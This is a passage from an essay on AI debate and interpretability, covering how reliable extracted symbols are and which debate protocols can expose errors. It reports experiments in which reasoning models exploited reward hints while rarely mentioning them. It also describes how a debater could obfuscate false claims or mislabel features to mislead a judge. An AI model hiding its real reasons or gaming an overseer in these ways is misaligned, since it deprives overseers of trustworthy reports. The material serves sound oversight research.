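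Some evidence from engineering appears to favor the sceptics, but it is hard to interpret. Lappin, in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, reviews attempts to insert symbolic structure into neural networks. Adding grammatical trees to BERT, an early language model, usually improved its scores by only 1% to 2%. He suggests that networks and symbolic systems may represent regularities differently. However, adding trees would also help little if the network had already learned most of the structure in them.

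### Symbols as descriptions of thought

A middle position is that symbols are useful for describing thought but that thought isn't made of them. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell distinguish the neural activity that encodes the word "peach" from the activity that encodes the fruit. Seeing a peach directly produces the activity for the fruit, and may or may not produce the activity for the word. They hypothesize that symbols let us explain our thinking to ourselves and others, and that they also constrain what we infer and learn. They offer this as an account of people and a design for future AI systems. It suggests that a debater's symbols could explain a decision well enough for a judge while leaving out much of what produced it.

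Griffiths and colleagues think modern networks weaken the old argument for symbols in the mind. People used to cite the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways as evidence of symbolic processing, but language models now do this too. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared in no sentence of its training data. If a network without built-in symbols can do this, the same ability in people is not strong evidence that their minds use symbols.

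They would reserve symbols for describing the problem that a system solves, which the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. They think networks may give the better account of how the system solves it, which is the algorithmic level. They leave open the possibility that researchers will find symbolic systems implemented inside networks. McCoy co-wrote both this paper and the later one, whose results make that possibility more likely than it looked in 2025.

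The distinction between levels helps to sort the claims in a debate. "The model is adding two numbers" describes the problem, so a judge can use it to work out the correct answer, but it doesn't explain why the model got the sum wrong. Similarly, Griffiths and colleagues note that changing the capitalisation or misspelling a word can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request unsafely. The symbol "dangerous request" applies to both the original and the altered text, so an argument that uses only this symbol cannot explain why the model refused one and answered the other.

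### Small errors in a chain of arguments

A symbol that is slightly wrong may do little harm by itself. The risk grows when an argument depends on several symbols in a row. Suppose a debater explains a refused loan in five steps:

1. The applicant's address activated a feature for "low-income district".
2. That feature activated one for "unstable job".
3. This activated a feature for "missed payments".
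4. This activated a feature for "likely default".
5. The last feature caused the refusal.

If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five steps are right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, and all ten steps of a ten-step argument are right about 60% of the time. If each step were only as reliable as the average edit in the GPT-OSS experiments, all five would be right 60% of the time, although a successful edit is not quite the same as a correct step in an argument.

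The calculation assumes that the explanation needs every step, that all the steps are equally reliable, and that errors in different steps are independent. The last assumption is probably false, since one badly chosen codebook or one poor verbaliser could cause errors in several steps at once. The whole chain would be right 95% of the time if the errors always occurred together and 75% of the time if they never overlapped, so independence is close to the worst case for five steps.

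A debater's choice of argument may matter more than any of this. The 95% is an average over many steps. A debater trying to win will look for the chain of steps that best supports the assigned answer, and that chain may well contain more errors than average.

A failed step doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false. The model might have refused the loan because of the address without representing anything about missed payments. Some methods, such as Visual Debates and FAX, also avoid long chains. Each of their symbols bears directly on the label, so one bad symbol does not undermine the others. Attribution graphs and the merged networks of *SpArX* can contain many steps between the input and the output, so a bad step is more likely to undermine arguments drawn from them.

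### Exact symbols with the wrong meaning

An argument can also fail when every symbol fits the network perfectly. Suppose a unit is active for exactly the loan applications that list no employer, and someone labels it "unemployed". The unit is also active for retired people with large pensions. A debater who says the model treated such an applicant as unemployed would mislead the judge, even if every number in the argument were correct. This differs from concept leakage, in which a score contains extra information, because here the unit's value is clear and only the label is wrong. If the unit were an unnamed codebook entry, it would at least be obvious that someone still had to work out its meaning.

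A good label should predict when the unit is active and how the output changes when someone alters the unit. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first kind of prediction in 2023. They gave GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model, and had it write a short description of what the texts had in common. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other texts. The score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The researchers tested all 307,200 neurons in the model's main processing layers, and just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

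Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined descriptions from the high-scoring group more strictly. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and no others, and found high error rates. They also tested the second requirement by copying activations from one text into the model's processing of another, to see whether the output changed as the description implied. They found little or no evidence that it did.

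These results count against labelling single neurons, but the cause may be the neurons as much as the labels. Many neurons are polysemantic, and no short description would fit them, however well written. The edits to GPT-OSS worked far more often, but there the researchers chose the meanings first and then searched for the numbers that carried them, which is easier than finding words for a unit after training. A debate about an unexpected decision will more often need the harder kind of labelling, because nobody knows beforehand which concepts will matter.

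### Learning the network's concepts

If a network's concept has no name, the judge could try to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its latent space for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the corresponding concept from example positions and the concept seemed absent from human games.

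Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied similar positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally they tried a new set without help. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, although nobody had defined any of the concepts for them.

This is encouraging evidence that people can sometimes learn a concept that started out as a direction in a network's latent space. The evidence is limited because there were few participants, and because it is hard to tell whether they learned the intended concept or a similar one that led to the same moves. The researchers had also discarded most of the candidate concepts before anyone tried to teach them.

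A judge in a debate would be in a harder position than the grandmasters. They had decades of experience with chess, while the judge is usually weaker than the debaters. Researchers who wanted them to learn had also chosen their examples. If a debater chose the examples, it could pick ones that made the concept look more relevant to its case than it was.

### Arguing in the model's own words

All of these difficulties come from translating activations. The practical alternative is to skip this step and let language models argue in ordinary sentences. This removes extraction error, because nobody has to find a unit, label it or train a verbaliser. The judge also already knows the vocabulary.

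Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of debate by having language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The method required no knowledge of what was happening inside the debaters.

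A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning cited the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

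In most of these cases, the model's written steps left out what changed its answer. This fits poorly with Smolensky's exception for rule-following, because a model that writes out its reasoning one step at a time seems like the kind of system that symbols should describe well. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may omit such influences less often.

How much this matters depends on the question. In a debate about the story, a debater's reasons can be good even if they did not cause its answer, because the judge can check them against the quotations. But if the debate is about why a bank's model refused a loan, the dispute is about causes, so a plausible reason that had no effect on the refusal is wrong.

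An opponent can still test stated reasons without reading activations. To check whether a hint influenced the answer, it can delete the hint, rerun the model and show the judge whether the answer changes. But it first has to identify the hint as a possible influence, and verbalised activations could help with that, as they did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

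## Whether a description that fits is also faithful

Most of the methods described so far score highly. Latent Debate agreed with one language model on 97% of claims, FAX reproduced one classifier's labels on 99% of images, and Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Researchers who build such methods usually treat a high score as a sign that the symbols match something inside the network, but critics answer that a wrong description could score just as well.

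Which side is right depends on how well wrong descriptions score. A score of 97% is strong evidence for a description if very few wrong ones reach it, but hardly any evidence if most do. The most useful experiments therefore test wrong descriptions on purpose, for instance by explaining a network that has learned nothing.

### Interchange interventions

In the theory of causal abstraction, a symbolic model is faithful to a network if setting one of the model's variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published the definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues later adapted it to neural networks.

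Suppose a network adds three numbers. A debater claims that it adds the first two, holds the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. An interchange intervention tests the claim in four steps:

1. Run the network on 2, 3 and 4. It outputs 9. If the claim is right, the neurons hold 5.
2. Run it on 1, 6 and 7, and record the activations of the same neurons. If the claim is right, they now hold 7.
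3. Run it on 2, 3 and 4 again, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the output with the claim's prediction, which is 7 + 4 = 11.

This is a demanding prediction because 11 is the wrong answer to both sums. If the neurons held something else, the swap would normally give a different output:

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 4 = 11 |
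| First number only | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 13 = 15 |
| Sum of all three | 14 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. It is a stricter test of a description than fidelity. Any correct method of addition has perfect fidelity to this network, whichever two numbers it adds first, but most such methods would predict the wrong output after the swap.

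Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so there may be no group of neurons that can be swapped to change that variable alone. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses a reversible mapping, usually a rotation, to rewrite the activation in new coordinates. It then swaps one or more of these coordinates and converts the result back. Training adjusts the mapping so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible.

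### Mappings that do the work themselves

Training the mapping can produce a good fit even when the description isn't faithful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it.

For example, suppose one layer of the adding network holds the three numbers a, b and c, and the next layer adds them. A debater claims that the network instead finds the larger of a and b, doubles it, subtracts the gap between a and b, and adds c. This procedure always gives the right sum (for 2, 3 and 4, it gives 6 − 1 + 4 = 9), but it isn't how the network computes it.

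The debater then supplies a mapping that rewrites (a, b, c) as (the larger of a and b, a − b, c). The mapping is reversible because the larger number and the signed difference determine a and b. It turns (2, 3, 4) into (3, −1, 4). For the numbers 1, 6 and 7, the first coordinate is 6. Replacing the 3 with this 6 gives (6, −1, 4), which converts back to (5, 6, 4), and the network outputs 15. The debater's procedure also predicts 12 − 1 + 4 = 15. Every other swap will match too, even though the network only adds and it is the mapping that finds the larger number.

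The general proof relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that no layer loses information about the input. The mapping can therefore identify the input from an activation and look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have had. The second is that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. When a swap creates a combination that never occurs naturally, the mapping can convert it into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. In effect, the mapping can be an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues think real networks come close to meeting these assumptions, although they acknowledge exceptions.

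Requiring the mapping to be linear blocks the argument. A rotation can only form weighted sums of the activations, so it cannot pick out the larger of two numbers, and the strange procedure fails the test. But a linear mapping also misses any variable that the network really encodes non-linearly, and growing evidence suggests that networks encode some variables this way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

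Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used small language models from the Pythia family, with up to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. With a sufficiently complex mapping, the researchers aligned this algorithm perfectly with models that still had random weights and could not do the task. The proof doesn't cover such models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the largest model had learned the task.

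That last result suggests that linear mappings are trustworthy, and the researchers are inclined to agree, though they say they cannot justify this formally. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be supplying part of the solution.

By the theorem, a suitable mapping exists, but training may not find it. On another task, one of the algorithms stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear mapping, probably because the mapping was too small. On the sentences about mangoes and the like, the mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, as a lookup table would, because it has no entry for a new name.

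McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS using a linear formula. This limits how much of their result could come from the formula alone, so the theorem casts little doubt on the result.

### Incompatible explanations with perfect scores

Two rival descriptions can fit a network equally well even when the mapping is linear. In the adding network, one rotation makes a + b a single coordinate, and another does the same for b + c. One debater could claim that the network adds a and b first, and the other that it adds b and c first. Swapping the first coordinate gives 11 and swapping the second gives 15, as the respective claims predict. Both claims would have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy but be wrong, because the network adds all three numbers at once.

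In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

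The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

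As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match in the second search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either.

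These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones. They think anyone who claims the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. If it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations would too. This seems right for some debates. If every explanation that passes the tests makes a loan refusal depend on the applicant's address, the judge does not need to choose among them. But if only some do, a perfect score for one debater's explanation does not show whether the refusal depended on the address.

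### Features of random networks

FAX reproduced the labels of an untrained classifier 97% of the time, and sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the trained weights.

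They scored the features much as Bills and colleagues scored neurons. A language model described each feature, then received texts with certain words highlighted and had to judge, using only the description, whether those words had activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

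The score does carry some information, because it was close to chance in a further control. The researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of every word, so that the same word never had the same numbers twice. This suggests that the method detects regularities in the text that remain even after the text passes through a random network. If the word "bank" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "bank" whether or not the network has learned anything about banks.

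The two kinds of feature differed in a way the standard score did not capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random models they mostly still responded to only one word or a few.

Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a simple computation, which includes passing on the structure of its input, and that the features may describe this computation faithfully. A debater who cites a "bank" feature could therefore be telling the truth about the network, but the judge would learn only that the text contained the word "bank".

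### Random features of trained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment by keeping the trained network and making the features partly random. Before that, they tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as features do in real models.

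All four types of autoencoder tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and one of the others recovered 3 out of 3,200. So sparse autoencoders can find the right features, but we can't tell from a good reconstruction whether they have.

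For the second part, the researchers trained three deliberately weakened autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. In the third, the pattern of inputs that activated each feature was random. The next table compares them with fully trained autoencoders.

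| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying for debate. Edits are interventions, which are supposed to be the stronger kind of evidence, but partly random features passed the editing test as often as trained ones. A successful edit may therefore show only that the features contain enough information to steer the model, which could be true of many different sets of features.

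Some of the apparent success of random features may come from learning, because the directions with limited movement only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues are right that a method should clearly beat such a baseline before anyone relies on it.

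### What a verbaliser adds to the input

Descriptions written as sentences can score well without describing the network for a different reason. A verbaliser is a language model, so it may recover the input from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge of the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verbalisers reveal anything that a reader of the input could not have worked out.

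They studied two methods, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT is the training method from the LatentQA paper. Patchscopes requires no training. It inserts an activation into a model's processing of an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model complete it. The questions came from earlier evaluations and were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave a model the original text and the question but no activations.

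| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the control on average. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that LIT does more than recover the input text, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

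A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the verbaliser doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other details, and trained the target model on their biographies. In the first version of the biographies, the details matched what one might guess from the person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In the second, they shuffled the details among the people, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In the third, they made up all the names and details. Both methods scored zero on all six questions, although the target model had learned the answers.

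They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbaliser had learned about the invented people. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, because the target model's activations could not contain the answers. Instead, the two methods gave the correct answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the information can only have come from the verbaliser.

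In the earlier example of the refused loan, a verbaliser produced the sentence "Applicant from a low-income district, default likely". A judge cannot tell from this sentence whether the bank's model associated the district with default, or whether it only represented the address and the verbaliser added the association from its own stereotypes.

The tests used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions, and did not cover NLAs. The Activation Oracles described earlier did better on a similar test. Their scores were still low, but suggest that verbalisers can sometimes report what the target model has learned.

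### False descriptions that reconstruct well

An NLA has to produce a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation, which might seem to force the description to be accurate. In July 2026, researchers tested this by starting NLAs from deliberately false descriptions. They kept Anthropic's training procedure and changed only Claude's initial guesses about what the model was thinking.

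They called a statement plausible if it was true of the text the target model had read. For a passage about greyhounds, "the text is about dogs" is plausible. They avoided the word "true" because nobody knows for certain what the model's computation contains. An implausible statement probably misdescribes the computation too, but they could not rule out that it was accurate.

The target model was Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used Anthropic's released code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. For the control, Claude guessed as usual. For the main experiment, they told Claude to replace each guess with related nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLAs' statements about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit where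 appropriate.

| | Ordinary start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the control, scoring only 0.02 lower, even though 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The control made about eleven times as many plausible statements. Reinforcement learning also made the control less truthful, whereas the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's experiments.

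The researchers suggest two ways this could happen. One is that a few true words may be enough for the reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the part of a description about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA trained on that part alone reached 0.67.

Alternatively, the false statements may form a code. If texts about textiles regularly lead to claims about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn that fishing villages mean textiles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, but paraphrasing would not expose this kind, because it keeps the false claims.

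Other changes to the starting descriptions had little lasting effect. When the researchers ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the call within 100 steps. When they had Claude include a love of Carthage in its guesses, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Descriptions have a limited length, so training removes words that don't help to rebuild the activation, but it seems to have much less effect on falsehoods that do help.

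A quick follow-up started an NLA from the last 64 tokens of the text itself. The resulting descriptions loosely imitated the text, sometimes getting the theme right but usually getting the details wrong. The NLA explained 67% of the variance, the same as a new control. Three very different styles of description had now reached nearly the same score.

The researchers stress that they used one small, rather dated model and little training data. Their ordinary NLA was much less truthful than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives some hope that larger models do better. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named things and 24% about details. However, it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either NLA in the table, so here too the reconstruction score was a poor guide to the truth.

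The experiment measured whether the descriptions were true of the text, which is different from whether they were faithful to the model. It therefore does little to weaken the best evidence for NLAs, which came from editing descriptions and from finding the faulty training data behind the Russian replies.

### Checks before a debater may cite a symbol

Defenders of these methods can accept all these results and reply that they are evidence against the scores rather than the symbols. They can offer better tests, although each must be used with some care.

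Interventions are still more informative than agreement, as long as they include a control. If an edit along a feature's direction changes the answer in nine of ten runs, the judge also needs to know how often an equally large edit in a random direction changes it.

Testing predictions on new inputs helps only if those inputs differ from the training inputs in the ways that matter. The mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained did well on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were unfamiliar. Researchers can plant facts in a model so that they know the right answer, but the verbaliser must not be able to guess those facts, and success with them may not carry over to what a model learned naturally. Restricting the mapping prevents the worst kind of cheating but may miss variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

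The next table turns these answers into checks that an extracted argument should pass, and gives the results for methods that have faced them.

| Check | Results so far |
|---|---|
| The method clearly beats a control, such as a random network or a reader with only the input | FAX scored 0.97 on an untrained classifier. Sparse features barely beat partly random ones. LIT and Patchscopes did not beat the input text. Latent Debate had no significant advantage over simpler readings. |
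| Changing the symbol inside the original network changes the output as predicted | McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS worked 90.3% of the time. Edits to NLA descriptions worked about half the time. Concept bottlenecks pass by construction, but leakage can make the concept's name misleading. |
| The result holds for inputs that differ from those used to find the symbol | Non-linear mappings failed on new names. Latent Debate's error detector fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on other datasets. |
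| The method recovers something that researchers planted | Sparse autoencoders found 7% to 43% of planted directions of varying frequency. Activation Oracles named a secret word 21% of the time. Agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of auditing games. |
| The mapping is simple, and rival explanations fail the same tests | Potyka's graphs need no mapping. For a small network that reverses lists, one choice of roles fitted well and another did not. For XOR, many rivals passed. |

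The measures used for FAX, Visual Debates and *SpArX* do not count towards the second check, because none of them involves changing a symbol inside the original network.

No method in the table has passed all five checks, but a debater who cites a symbol can still give the judge the existing results for that symbol. For example, the debater could say, "Removing this feature reversed the refusal in 18 of 20 similar applications, and removing a random feature did so in 2." The judge can check this by running the model again, but would have to trust the whole method to accept "The model represented the district as poor."

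## Whether debate corrects errors in the extracted symbols

A single explanation can contain dozens of symbols, and few judges will have time to run the checks above on each one. Supporters of debate can answer that the opponent will do it. An opponent with access to the same activations can search them for evidence against a claim, and it is rewarded for showing that the claim is false. Extraction methods don't have to be very reliable if this process exposes the errors that matter. But if it fails to expose them, debate could do harm, because a judge may well trust a symbol more after it has survived an attack.

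### Debate with transparency tools

In a 2020 proposal called debate with transparency tools, a model named Alice learns to win debates against a copy of itself named Bob, with a human as judge. Each debater can cross-examine earlier copies of the other. For example, Bob can question Alice as she was two moves ago, and the judge sees her answer. Each debater also has tools for looking inside the other, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deception in the other's activations. The same reasoning applies to the simpler case where two debaters look inside a third network, such as a bank's loan model.

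The hopeful argument needs five premises:

1. The opponent has the same access to the network as the debater who makes the claim.
2. It can find a false claim without doing much more work than it took to make the claim.
3. It can state the fault in terms that the rules allow and the judge understands.
4. The judge can tell a sound objection from a spurious one.
5. Training has taught the opponent that exposing errors wins debates.

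The first premise mostly depends on how the rules are written, although a bank may be unwilling to give an outsider its model's activations. The fifth premise is less certain. The 2020 proposal points out that debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, that inspecting it wins debates, and what to look for. They would seem to need deceptive models to practise catching deception, but the method is meant to avoid producing such models. This is less of a problem for the bank's network, because researchers could plant harmless errors in an explanation and reward the opponent for finding them.

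### Misused, mislabelled and missing symbols

An opponent can find and state some kinds of fault but not others. Suppose a bank's network adds the contributions of three units and refuses a loan if the total is above 1.

| Unit | Contribution | Active when | Symbol available to debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | the applicant has other debts | "debts" |
| 2 | 0.7 | the application lists no employer | "unemployed" |
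| 3 | 0.8 | the address is in certain districts | none |

A pensioner with no debts applies from one of those districts. Units 2 and 3 are active, the total is 1.5, and the network refuses the application. If either unit had been inactive, the total would have been below 1, so the refusal depended on both.

A debater might misuse a sound symbol by claiming that the network refused because of her debts. The opponent only has to point out that unit 1 is at zero, and the judge can confirm this from the recorded activations.

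The debater does better with unit 2, the mislabelled unit from an earlier example, and claims that the network refused her application because she is unemployed. The unit is active, and switching it off turns the refusal into an approval, so both measurements support the claim. The opponent can object that she is retired, but the debater will reply that the network misclassified her as unemployed. The activations for this one application can't show that the label is wrong, because the label is also a claim about other applications. The opponent has to run the network again to expose the error, for instance on an unemployed man who has entered his last employer. Unit 2 stays off for him, but a unit for unemployment should turn on.

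The third fault is that the vocabulary lacks a symbol for the district. The opponent can read unit 3 as easily as the other two, but if the rules allow only the listed symbols, it can't say what the unit responds to. At best it can point out that 0.7 is not above 1, so something must be missing. It can't do even that if the debaters are discussing a surrogate. If most applicants without an employer live in those districts, a surrogate with only two symbols can give "unemployed" a weight of 1.5 and reproduce nearly all the network's refusals. Both debaters would then agree on an explanation that seems complete but leaves out the address.

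The argument that debate corrects errors therefore works well for misused symbols, which are also the errors a judge could most easily have caught alone. Several of the failures described earlier are of the other two kinds, wrong labels and missing symbols. The neuron that responded to both whiskers and headlights was mislabeled, and the sofa had no symbol.

### Changing the rules

One remedy is to give each debater its own vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders find partly different features when trained from different random seeds, so a second dictionary might contain the district feature that the first one lacks. FAX already gives its agents separate codebooks and lets each decide privately whether an argument is an attack or a support. However, the same training process produces the codebooks and the surrogate, so the codebooks will probably miss what the surrogate misses. Separate vocabularies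 also give the judge two descriptions of the same network, both of which may fit it.

Alternatively, the rules could let the opponent propose a new symbol during the debate. It might submit a direction in the latent space, label it "district", and show that removing it reverses the refusal. But debaters might search for directions that suit them. If one random direction in a hundred reverses this refusal by chance, a debater who tries 200 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The rules would have to make the debater fix the direction and its meaning before someone else chooses the applications for the test.

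The most useful change would probably be to let the judge order runs of the network after both debaters have stated their predictions. For the unemployed man who listed his last employer, one debater would have to predict that unit 2 will be active and the other that it won't. The judge could then see who was right without understanding the unit. The missing symbol would also matter less, because the opponent could ask in ordinary words for a run on the same application with a different address. This is how the debater in the earlier loan example got its best evidence.

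Someone still has to suspect that the address is wrong before running such a test. The tests also take time, and an explanation with hundreds of parts may need more of them than anyone can run.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent cannot find the false one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that an enormous number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but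 to know which, Bob would have to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. He picks a range, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor. The judge checks that number, and Alice wins.

In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, Bob could always identify which half of Alice's count was wrong, but only because both debaters had unlimited computing power in that theory.

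Claims about a network's arithmetic are difficult to obfuscate, since the opponent can rerun the network and compare every value. Labels are easier to obfuscate because they are harder to check. For example, "This feature is active only for low-income districts" is a claim about every possible application. One counterexample refutes it, but finding one may take a long search. An opponent might also show, by changing the address on an application, that an explanation with 50 labelled features reaches the wrong conclusion, but not know which label is wrong.

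### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but her opponent Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until the last round, which human judgement decides.

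Suppose Alice supports her main claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, so he can reject the main claim without locating the error. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, but she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

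R = s × (outcome − p)

Here p is Bob's estimate, the outcome is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if false, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she accepted the estimate. Suppose she says that 0.9 is too high. If the subclaim is false she gets 0.9, and if it is true she loses 0.1. If the subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, her average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so on average she gains nothing by challenging an accurate estimate. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one, and the stakes grow from round to round so that an honest Alice can make up for early losses.

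The main theorem has two halves. An honest Alice who meets certain conditions earns at least a known minimum on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who keeps her average reward low unless her answers are usually right. This second half holds even if she obfuscates. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.)

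The honest Alice must meet two fairly strict conditions. She must know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the claim that most studies support it became false, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

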